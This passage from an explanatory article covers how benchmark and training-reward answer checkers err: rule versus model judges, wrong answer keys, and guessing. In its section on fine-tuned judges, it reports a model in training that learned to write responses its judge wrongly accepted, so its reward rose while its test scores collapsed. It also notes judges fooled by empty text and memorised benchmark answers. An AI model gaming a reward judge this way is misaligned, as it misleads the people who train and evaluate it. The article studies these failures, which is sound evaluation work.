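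Xu and colleagues found that differences in wording were the most common cause, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came second and notation third. Xin found that the main cause was spaces and punctuation, but the two audits tested different checkers, and Xin used answers rewritten by fixed rules rather than responses written freely by a model. Cleaning up the text would therefore fix most of the errors in Xin's test but fewer of those in real responses.

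Some of the 87,000 answers may be correct only by a lenient standard. For example, Xu and colleagues accept 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7 and 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%. Rejecting 85.71 was correct if the task's author wanted an exact value, as was rejecting 1.3% if the author wanted two decimal places.

### Harder answer types

Matching gets harder outside mathematics, where more answers contain words, units or several parts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers had an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science. Recall is the share of correct answers a checker accepts, so on average these checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in science.

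*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark, uses a different rule for each of nine answer types to limit such errors. The types include numbers, equations, intervals, ordered lists and short phrases such as "tidal forces". If an answer has several components, the checker applies the appropriate rule to each. A language model assigned the types beforehand, so the checker could apply the wrong rule if the model mislabelled an answer.

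On the benchmark, the rules check each answer first, and a language model reviews whatever they reject. This review can recover correct answers, but it can't catch wrong ones that the rules have accepted. For training rewards, Chen and colleagues use only the rules, because the model being trained might learn to fool the language model. A correct answer in an unusual form can therefore count on the benchmark but earn no reward in training.

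Comparing the two stages can give an estimate of the rules' recall. If the rules accept 80 answers and the language model recovers another 20, the estimate is 80 / 100, or 0.80. This assumes that all 100 answers are correct and that no correct answer was rejected by both stages. If both stages rejected another 25 correct answers, the true recall is 80 / 125, or 0.64. A high estimate mainly shows that the two stages agree.

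A checker is also more likely to reject a correct solution when the problem has several parts. *StudyBench* has 90 olympiad problems with 280 parts, about three each, and gives a model full credit for a problem only if the checker accepts every part in the same attempt. If the checker wrongly rejected each correct part 10% of the time, independently, it would accept a fully correct solution to a three-part problem only 73% of the time.

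Some developers avoid these difficulties by removing the mathematics problems that cause them. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, kept only problems whose final answer was a single numerical expression, because automatic checking was unreliable on many of the others. They also removed proofs, ambiguous questions and problems with several parts. This filtering probably reduced false negatives, but a low error rate on a dataset chosen this way is weak evidence of how well the same checker would work on sets, intervals or answers in words.

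## Does a language model compare answers better than fixed rules?

A developer can have a language model compare each answer with the reference, instead of leaving out problems whose answers are hard for rules to check. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference for an angle is π/4 and the response is 45°. The rules rejected this answer, but a small DeepSeek model converted the degrees to radians and accepted it. The rules also rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference was C(n,4), the number of ways to choose four things from n, although the two are equal.

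### Judging everything, or only what the rules reject

A language model can replace the rules and judge every answer, or it can judge only the answers the rules reject. The second option is a two-stage check that accepts an answer if either the rules or the model accepts it, and it needs fewer calls to the model.

A correct response fails the two-stage check only if both stages reject it. A wrong response passes if the rules accept it, or if the rules reject it and the model accepts it. If the two stages err independently, both among correct responses and among wrong ones, then:

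- False-negative rate = (rules' false-negative rate) × (model's false-negative rate)
- False-positive rate = (rules' false-positive rate) + (1 − rules' false-positive rate) × (model's false-positive rate)

The second stage never overturns an acceptance, so it can't lower the false-positive rate, whether or not the errors are independent.

Suppose the rules reject 15% of correct answers and accept 0.5% of wrong ones, while the model rejects 10% and accepts 4%. The two-stage check rejects 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of correct answers and accepts 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.04 = 4.5% of wrong ones.

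| | Rules alone | Model alone | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.845 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Precision if 50% of responses are correct | 99.4% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Precision if 5% are correct | 89.9% | 54.2% | 53.6% |

The two-stage check has by far the highest J. But when correct responses are rare, nearly half of the responses it accepts are wrong, so someone collecting correct solutions might prefer the rules alone.

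Adding the model raises J only if the correct answers it recovers outweigh the wrong ones it lets in:

(rules' false-negative rate) × (1 − model's false-negative rate) > (1 − rules' false-positive rate) × (model's false-positive rate)

This holds even if the model's errors aren't independent of the rules' errors, as long as the model's two rates are measured on responses that the rules rejected. Cai and colleagues measured such rates for TinyV, a small judge model that Xu and colleagues built for this second stage. It accepted 93% of the correct answers the rules had rejected and 3% of the wrong ones. If the rules accept no wrong answers, adding TinyV raises J when they reject more than about 3.2% (0.03 / 0.93) of correct answers and lowers J when they reject less.

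### The two stages often miss the same answers

An answer that is hard for rules to match is often hard for a model too, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In Huang and colleagues' data on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems used for training, Math-Verify rejected 6.5% of correct responses. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with about 7 billion parameters, rejected 6.2% when it judged every answer. If their errors were independent, the two-stage check would reject only 0.4% of correct responses. It actually rejected 2.6%, because Qwen accepted only 59% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

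Cai and colleagues give an example in which their rule-based checker and their model judge both rejected a correct response. The reference was 448/15625 and the response was 0.028672, which is exactly equal. Math-Verify, which can do the division, accepted the response.

### How the judges compare on mathematics

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. The table covers the responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Each figure is an average over the four sets, and every two-stage check runs Math-Verify first.

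| Model judge | False negatives, judge alone | Precision, judge alone | False negatives, two-stage | Precision, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Math-Verify alone) | 7.1% | 99.5% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.9% | 97.5% | 4.4% | 98.0% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 9.4% | 97.9% | 3.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5% | 99.2% | 4.2% | 99.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 4.8% | 99.3% | 1.9% | 99.4% |
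| general-verifier (1.5B) | 2.9% | 99.1% | 1.2% | 99.1% |

The two general-purpose models, used alone, were no better than the rules. The smaller one was much worse, partly because it generated too much reasoning on easy comparisons. xVerify and general-verifier, which other researchers had trained to compare answers, beat the rules. Every judge reduced false negatives when used as a second stage.

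The comparison between judges isn't quite even, because the specially trained ones were given the original problem, while the others were given only the two answers. The labels of correct and incorrect responses came from GPT-4o, another language model. Two people labelled 1,000 cases as a check, and GPT-4o's labels closely matched theirs (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Still, differences of a few tenths of a point in the table mean little.

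Rule-based checkers miss more correct answers outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance questions, Huang and colleagues found that three rule-based checkers kept a precision of 0.98 to 1.00, but their recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. Even within mathematics, Math-Verify's recall fell as the models writing the responses became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems that only stronger models solve, because their answers are more difficult to match.

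### A judge that did worse than the rules

Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on 500 responses to MATH-500, written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, while the judge rejected 81 correct responses and accepted 168 incorrect ones. Cai and colleagues don't name the judge in this comparison, but the judge in their main experiments is TinyV.

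The reported rates of 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% are these counts divided by all 500 responses. Gupta and Joshi quote the 10.4% for rule-based checking on MATH-500, but the share of correct responses that the rules rejected must be higher. Calculating that share requires the number of correct responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0% on MATH-500 in a separate test. If the rules accepted the same share here, they accepted 260 responses, and adding the 52 correct responses they rejected gives 312 correct responses. The rules would then have rejected 16.7% of the correct responses. The judge would have rejected 26.0% of them and accepted 89.4% of the wrong ones.

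If C of the 500 responses were correct, the judge's J is 1 − 81/C − 168/(500 − C), which is never above 0.04 for any possible C. The judge's verdicts therefore carried almost no information about which responses were correct.

This is hard to reconcile with the 93% and 3% that the same paper reports for TinyV. One possible reason is that the judge, as Cai and colleagues describe it, receives the problem and the response but not the reference answer, so it would have to solve the problem itself instead of comparing two answers. Another is that the responses came from a model before any reinforcement learning, and some were malformed. Language models acting as judges can be led to accept empty or irrelevant text.

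A model can also reject correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Matrices, sets and piecewise functions

A stronger model did much better on complex answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built PrincipiaBench, a benchmark whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. To choose a checker, they collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and had people decide which was right. o3 was right in 158 cases (94.05%) and Math-Verify in the other 10.

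The 94.05% is o3's accuracy on the 168 answers where it and Math-Verify disagreed, not its overall accuracy. If those 168 came from 1,000 answers, and both checkers were right whenever they agreed, o3 would be 99.0% accurate overall and Math-Verify 84.2%. If they came from 10,000, the figures would be 99.9% and 98.4%. The test also misses answers that both checkers misjudged.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose o3 to mark the benchmark. They also evaluated o3, which scored 62.90%, so it marked its own answers. Marking against a reference answer reduces the risk of o3 being biased towards its own answers but doesn't eliminate it.

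### What better comparison gains in training

Xu and colleagues trained models with a reward program that used TinyV as a second stage to recover correct answers the rules had rejected. They report faster learning and pass rates up to 10% higher than with rules alone. The average gain was smaller. Gupta and Joshi give final scores of 54.46 with these answers recovered and 51.82 without.

TinyV adds computation to training because the reward program has to run a second model. In one of Cai and colleagues' training runs, TinyV checked a random tenth of the answers that the rules had rejected, which took 7,963 calls. Checking every rejected answer would have taken roughly ten times as many.

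Their own results with TinyV were less encouraging. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after training with each kind of reward. The first four rows use TinyV, and the last uses CompassVerifier-3B, a larger judge.

| Model trained | Rules alone | Judge alone | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
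| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with CompassVerifier-3B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 33.0 |

Replacing the rules with TinyV lowered the average score of all four models. The two-stage check lowered it for three, but this was a weak test of the design because TinyV was run on only a tenth of the rejections, so it could recover at most about a tenth of the false negatives. Cai and colleagues used TinyV's verdicts mainly to estimate the rules' false-negative rate and correct the training step for it. Using CompassVerifier alone beat the rules on all six tests, though by only about a point on average.

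Huang and colleagues found a larger gain from the two-stage design. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, with Math-Verify as the first stage and the off-the-shelf 1.5B DeepSeek model as the second. The average score on six mathematics tests reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. The gain was 5.1 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.3 on OlympiadBench.

To get a better judge, they fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning improved the judge on the fixed set of responses, as the earlier table shows, but made it a worse source of reward. In the next table, all three judges are used as second stages. The first two rows show averages on the six mathematics tests, and the last row shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

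| Training set | Before training | Rules alone | With off-the-shelf DeepSeek judge | With general-verifier | With fine-tuned DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | – | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general) | 36.4 | 41.4 | – | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply after about 450 training steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the responses from the model being trained got worse. That model had learned to write responses that the judge wrongly accepted, and its test scores later collapsed. The table gives the best score from each run, whether it came before or after the collapse, so it understates the damage. On WebInstruct-Verified, even the best score was below the model's score before training.

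A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Those responses come from models that never trained against the judge, so they show little about what a model will write once it is rewarded for the judge's approval. The off-the-shelf judge was less accurate on the fixed set but didn't fail in this way, perhaps because the model in training wasn't strong enough to find its weaknesses, though a stronger model might find them.

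xVerify is also fine-tuned, but it gives its verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that this leaves less for a misleading response to influence. When they used xVerify-3B as the second stage on DeepScaleR, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, and the model finished with 21.7% on AIME 2024. The off-the-shelf DeepSeek judge had led to 20.4%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain over that judge is less than half a problem, although rules alone had reached only 15.3%.

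## How often is the reference answer itself wrong?

A better judge can't correct for a wrong reference answer. If the answer key gives 54 for 7 × 8, even a checker that compares answers flawlessly rejects every correct response, so its false-negative rate on that question is 100%. Its Youden's J is then zero at best, and negative if any response also gives 54.

### How keys go wrong

Question writers sometimes make mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name (HLE), with 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. One question concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what share of the draft the second model should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that the two passes use hardware routines that round differently. *HLE-Verified*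 (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the answer to exactly 1, because the question is about the algorithm and the rounding is a property of the hardware.

Other questions leave out something that the answer depends on. One question in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, asks for the lowest energy of a small magnetic system without saying which of two spin conventions to use. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two resulting energies differ by a factor of four, so a solver can get all the physics right and still not match the reference answer.

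A question can also have several right answers even if the key lists only one. If the task is to name a prime number between 20 and 30 and the key has 23, a matcher will reject 29.

Many benchmarks copy their questions from existing collections, and copying adds errors. The worked solution to one problem in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, ends with y = ½√x, but the answer field has "½, √x". According to *ASyMOB* (2025), the stray comma prevents rule-based checkers from recognising the right answer. *UGMathBench* (2025) took its problems from a homework system for students, and some make no sense alone because they rely on variables from an earlier problem.

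Choosing questions for their difficulty makes wrong keys more common. The makers of HLE designed it so that the leading models of the time would fail, and Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, attributes its high error rate to this selection method. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 95. Keeping only the questions the models fail leaves 19 sound questions and, unless a model repeats the question writer's mistake, all 5 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

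### What audits have found

The EvalPlus project found defects in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions by comparing them with solutions its researchers had written. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) sorts the 18 defects into three types. Ten solutions had faulty logic, including one that rejects 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. Five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were correct but slow. These defects matter most when someone adds tests to the benchmark and runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs, because a faulty solution then produces a faulty test. EvalPlus used its own solutions for this instead.

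MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes MMLU-Redux, a subset that annotators checked by hand. They traced questions to their original sources where they could and labelled the type of each error, but they did not replace MMLU's own answer keys. The researchers also tried to fix the errors automatically, but found this difficult even with the labels.

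FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents and independent experts. By Ríos's account, published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind HLE, later estimated the error rate at 18% in its own check. HLE's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

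Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided, and they published the result as a corrected benchmark. These counts greatly overstate the number of wrong reference answers, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which the grader doesn't use.

Their score table allows a better estimate of how many questions were changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If the changed questions account for all of the overall gain, they make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other six models gives 24% to 29%. Some changes only tidied notation, but in each of the five subjects that Zhai and colleagues repaired, most of the faulty answers were incorrect rather than vague or incomplete.

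Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit six benchmarks, including the physics part of HLE. To save time on that part, they reviewed only the 98 of 202 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. After they excluded the 86 questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions that the model always fails would raise its score to about 82%, so the gain comes mainly from shrinking the benchmark. The audit also left in any flawed question that the model had passed at least once.

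The physicists reviewed all 50 condensed matter theory problems in CMT-Benchmark, regardless of how the model had answered. This gives a fairer estimate of how many problems are flawed. They repaired 29 and excluded one, 60% of the total. Many of the flaws were missing assumptions rather than wrong reference answers. The repairs raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 61.0% to 87.2%.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of exceptionally hard mathematics problems. It released a second version in June, after people had reviewed the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. That figure includes any error that needed fixing, so the share of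 problems with a wrong answer may be smaller. Models' scores tended to rise while their rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A benchmark can therefore rank models roughly correctly even when it badly understates what they can do.

### The ceiling on a measured score

Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong key, and *a* the share of questions that a model answers correctly, which is assumed to be the same whether the key is right or wrong. If no response ever matches a wrong key, the model gets credit only where it is right and the key is too:

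measured score = *a* × (1 − *w*)

Even a perfect model can't score above 1 − *w*. With 5% of keys wrong, a model that is right 97% of the time scores 0.97 × 0.95 = 92.15%. The checker records the other 7.85% as failures. On 4.85% of all questions (0.97 × 0.05), the model is right and the key is wrong, so about 62% of the recorded failures are correct answers. The next table repeats this calculation for other models, still with 5% of keys wrong.

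| Model is right | Measured score | Recorded failures | Share of failures that are the key's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 33.5% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31.0% |
| 97% | 92.15% | 7.85% | 61.8% |
| 99% | 94.05% | 5.95% | 83.2% |

Wrong reference answers do little harm to a benchmark while models are weak, but they come to account for most recorded failures as models improve. If a model's true accuracy rises from 97% to 99%, its errors fall by two-thirds, but its recorded failures fall by only about a quarter.

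Wrong reference answers make it hard to tell a very reliable model from one that still makes occasional simple mistakes. To address this, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove as many wrong labels and ambiguous questions as they could. Leading models still failed some elementary word problems on these "platinum" versions. Someone who saw the same failures on the original benchmarks might have blamed them on wrong reference answers.

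The assumption that no response matches a wrong key is often nearly true. UGMathBench estimates that 2.7% of its problems are faulty, and no model tested could solve them. On HLE, however, models scored 8% to 20% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues later changed, perhaps because some faults were minor. If a model matches a share *m* of the wrong keys, its score is *a*(1 − *w*) + *mw*.

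A score above the ceiling is suspicious because a model can reach it only by matching some wrong reference answers. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model scores 97%, it must have matched at least 40% of the wrong ones, even if it got everything else right. When a model reproduces an author's mistake in a long calculation, the most likely explanation is that it saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 similarly reproduced details of SWE-bench fixes from memory.

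There are more innocent explanations too. In a multiple-choice test, a wrong response will sometimes match a wrong key by luck. A model can also share a misconception with the question's author. And the ceiling is uncertain if it comes from a small audit. Finding 5 wrong keys in a random sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, so the ceiling could be between about 89% and 98%.

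### Training on wrong keys

Some research suggests that wrong answer keys hardly matter in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that models can tolerate many randomly flipped rewards. In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained a model on keys that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of that achieved with correct keys.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many supposedly wrong answer keys were right. The keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the reference answers in DeepScaleR. In a random sample of 20, 8 were correct. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge to find keys that matched. They removed the matches, which made up 16.4% of the keys. In 9.0% of the original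 set, the reference had listed only one of several valid answers. Most of the other removed keys were correct answers in a different form.

The true share of correct keys may be higher than 16.4%. If it were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 keys would contain 8 or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. However, Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the final judge's verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

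They used the remaining 12,769 problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answer keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC, another American competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong.

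Training on these wrong keys strengthens mistakes the model was already inclined to make, because the keys are the model's own wrong answers. Suppose the model writes 16 responses to a problem, and 6 give the same wrong answer while 4 give the right one. If the key is that wrong answer, the training method described at the start gives each of the 6 a value of +1.29 and each of the others, including the 4 correct responses, −0.77. The average reward was 149% higher with these keys than with correct ones, and the model's responses became shorter and less varied. On AIME problems, their average length fell from 1,343 tokens (word pieces) to 932. The trained model did slightly better than before training when given a single attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points worse when given several.

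Random keys did more damage than keys taken from the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A key of 742 will usually match none of the 16 responses, so all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that round. When one response matches by accident, it gets +3.87, however bad its reasoning. With keys taken from the model's own mistakes, the rewarded responses at least tend to be coherent and properly formatted. This could explain the difference, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

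Human errors in real datasets also harm the models trained on them. Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 pairs from the training set of BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them, and 372 pairs (62%) needed some correction. Zhu and Kang then trained five models on the original pairs and again on the corrected ones, and tested them on a separate set that also had corrected answers. The models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower when trained on the original pairs.

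They also tried a method from Cai and colleagues that adjusts the rewards for a known error rate. It brought no consistent improvement, even when they gave it the 62% figure. The method assumes that errors are random, but a wrong key marks the right answer to that question wrong every time the model reaches it.

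## How often is a right answer a guess?

A matching answer can come from a guess even when the key is right and the comparison is flawless. Suppose the question is how many regions appear inside a circle when lines join each of five points on its edge to all the others, with no three lines crossing at one point. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A response that reaches 16 by continuing the doubling matches the key, but doubling is the wrong rule, because six points give 31 regions, not 32.

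A right answer reached by invalid reasoning is a false positive only if the task's author also wanted the reasoning to be valid, for instance to train another model on the solution.

### Correcting a score for guessing

In a multiple-choice test, luck is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. The observed score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. Solving for *s* gives the correction for guessing:

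known share = (observed − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A score of 70% on four-option questions gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%. The solver knew 60% of the answers, guessed the other 40%, and got a quarter of those guesses right, or 10% of the total. So one in seven of the right answers was a guess, though the formula can't show which ones.

The formula assumes that every guess is equally likely to land on any option, but solvers often know enough to eliminate some. If this solver could always rule out two of the four options, half of the guesses would succeed, and a score of 70% would mean that the solver knew only 40% of the answers. Tempting wrong options make guesses less likely to succeed. A solver who falls for them can score below 25%, and the formula then gives a negative share of known answers.

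Cohen's kappa applies the same correction to agreement between two judges:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but gave verdicts unrelated to the other's. If both accept 90% of responses, they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is only 0.5. When verdicts are more evenly split, chance agreement is lower, so the same rate of agreement gives a higher κ. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that a language-model grader agreed with checked labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, with a κ of 0.95, which implies a chance agreement of roughly 40%.

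### Repeated attempts and rewards

Developers often let a model try a question several times and count it as solved if any attempt is right. Eight blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). With ten options the figure is 57%, and with a thousand it is 0.8%. If a model scores 95% over eight attempts at four-option questions, putting 90% in place of 1/*k* in the correction gives a known share of only about 50%.

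Guessing also affects which responses earn a reward in training. If a model solves 10% of four-option questions by reasoning and guesses the rest, it gets another 22.5% right by luck, so guesses make up 69% of the rewarded responses. The table gives this share for other cases.

| Reasoning succeeds on | 4 options | 10 options | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of questions | 92.5% | 83.1% | 4.7% |
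| 10% | 69.2% | 47.4% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.01% |

Trying to reason is still rewarded more often than guessing blindly, 32.5% of the time compared with 25%. But lucky guesses reduce the advantage from 10 percentage points to 7.5.

### When the options give the answer away

A solver can sometimes pick the right option without reading the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, in one case by 33 points. The researchers found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this. The models could sometimes work out from the options what the question was.

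Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among options with the question removed. They tested it on items outside its training data.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (image questions, without the image) | 10% | 51% |
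| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

Accuracy from the options alone is slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though having ten options instead of four should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. Attempts to remove clues from the options have also had mixed results. A solver could do well on the original TruthfulQA by choosing the odd one out. The second version has only one wrong option per question, but the trained model still got 83%.

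These figures show how much information the options contain, but not that a model uses it when it can also see the question. Without the special training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. This makes it hard to choose the right correction for guessing. A score of 70% on MMLU-Pro corresponds to knowing 67% of the answers if a solver who knew none of them would score 10%, 61% if that solver would score 23%, and 49% if it would score 41%.

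### Taking the options away

A benchmark can avoid these clues by asking for a written answer and having a language model compare it with the reference. Chandak and colleagues tested this on the hardest level of MATH, with responses from Qwen2.5-7B. They used Scott's π to measure how well several grading methods agreed with Math-Verify's verdicts on the written answers. Scott's π is like Cohen's kappa, except that it calculates chance agreement from the two judges' average acceptance rate.

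Multiple choice had a π of 0.26, and 85% of its errors were false positives. Asking the model to judge each option separately raised π to 0.43. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged the written answers without a reference answer, and 0.98 when it had one. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference.

Blind guessing can't account for all of the gap. The model solved about 52% of the problems when it had to write its own answer. If it had also solved these in multiple-choice form, and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, π would have been about 0.75. The options probably also helped the model notice mistakes. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually work out an answer first, and if it isn't among the options, they try again or consider each option in turn. Outside a multiple-choice test, they would have no list of options to show them that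 their answer was wrong.

The researchers then had people grade written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that graded by comparing answers with the reference agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Multiple-choice verdicts matched the human grades much less closely. Using written answers instead of multiple choice lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20% and changed how some of the models ranked on both benchmarks.

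This comparison covers only questions that make sense without their options and have a single right answer. That excluded more than half of the original questions and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once.

### Guessing an open answer

Written answers can be guessed too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right 0.1% of the time. But the answers may not be spread evenly. If half of them were below 100, a random guess in that range would be right 0.5% of the time. A solver who can't see the question does best by always giving the most common answer. If that answer were correct for 3% of questions, the solver would be right thirty times as often as with a uniform guess.

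Partial knowledge helps even more. A solver who can show that the answer is a positive multiple of 60 has only 16 candidates left, so a guess succeeds about 6% of the time. Counting questions often have few plausible answers. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The right answer is 1, but if the word had contained two Ds, some of these responses would have been marked correct.

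The wording of a response gives little sign that it is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which some questions left out what they referred to, so a model had to assume something to answer. Such answers were right 48% of the time. Of 471 answers, 27 stated the assumption or mentioned the missing information first. Across the whole test, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Models hedged somewhat more on incomplete questions, even when their answers were right, but hedging did not distinguish right guesses from wrong ones.

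### Checking the reasoning behind the answer

Finding out how many right answers come from bad reasoning requires reading the solutions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) does this for 32 questions, selected because a baseline model had answered them correctly at least once in 32 attempts but never with valid reasoning.

| Model | Right answers | With faulty reasoning | With sound reasoning |
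|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 (13.8%) | 25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 (29.6%) | 19 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 26 | 11 (42.3%) | 15 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48.0%) | 13 |

Every question in the set was one where a faulty method was known to produce the right answer, so the percentages are not typical rates. But they show how much an answer matcher can understate the difference between models. GPT-5-thinking got 29 right answers to o4-mini's 25, but 25 sound solutions to o4-mini's 13. All four models date from 2025, and the counts are small. Four of GPT-5-thinking's 29 right answers lacked a sound solution, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 32%.

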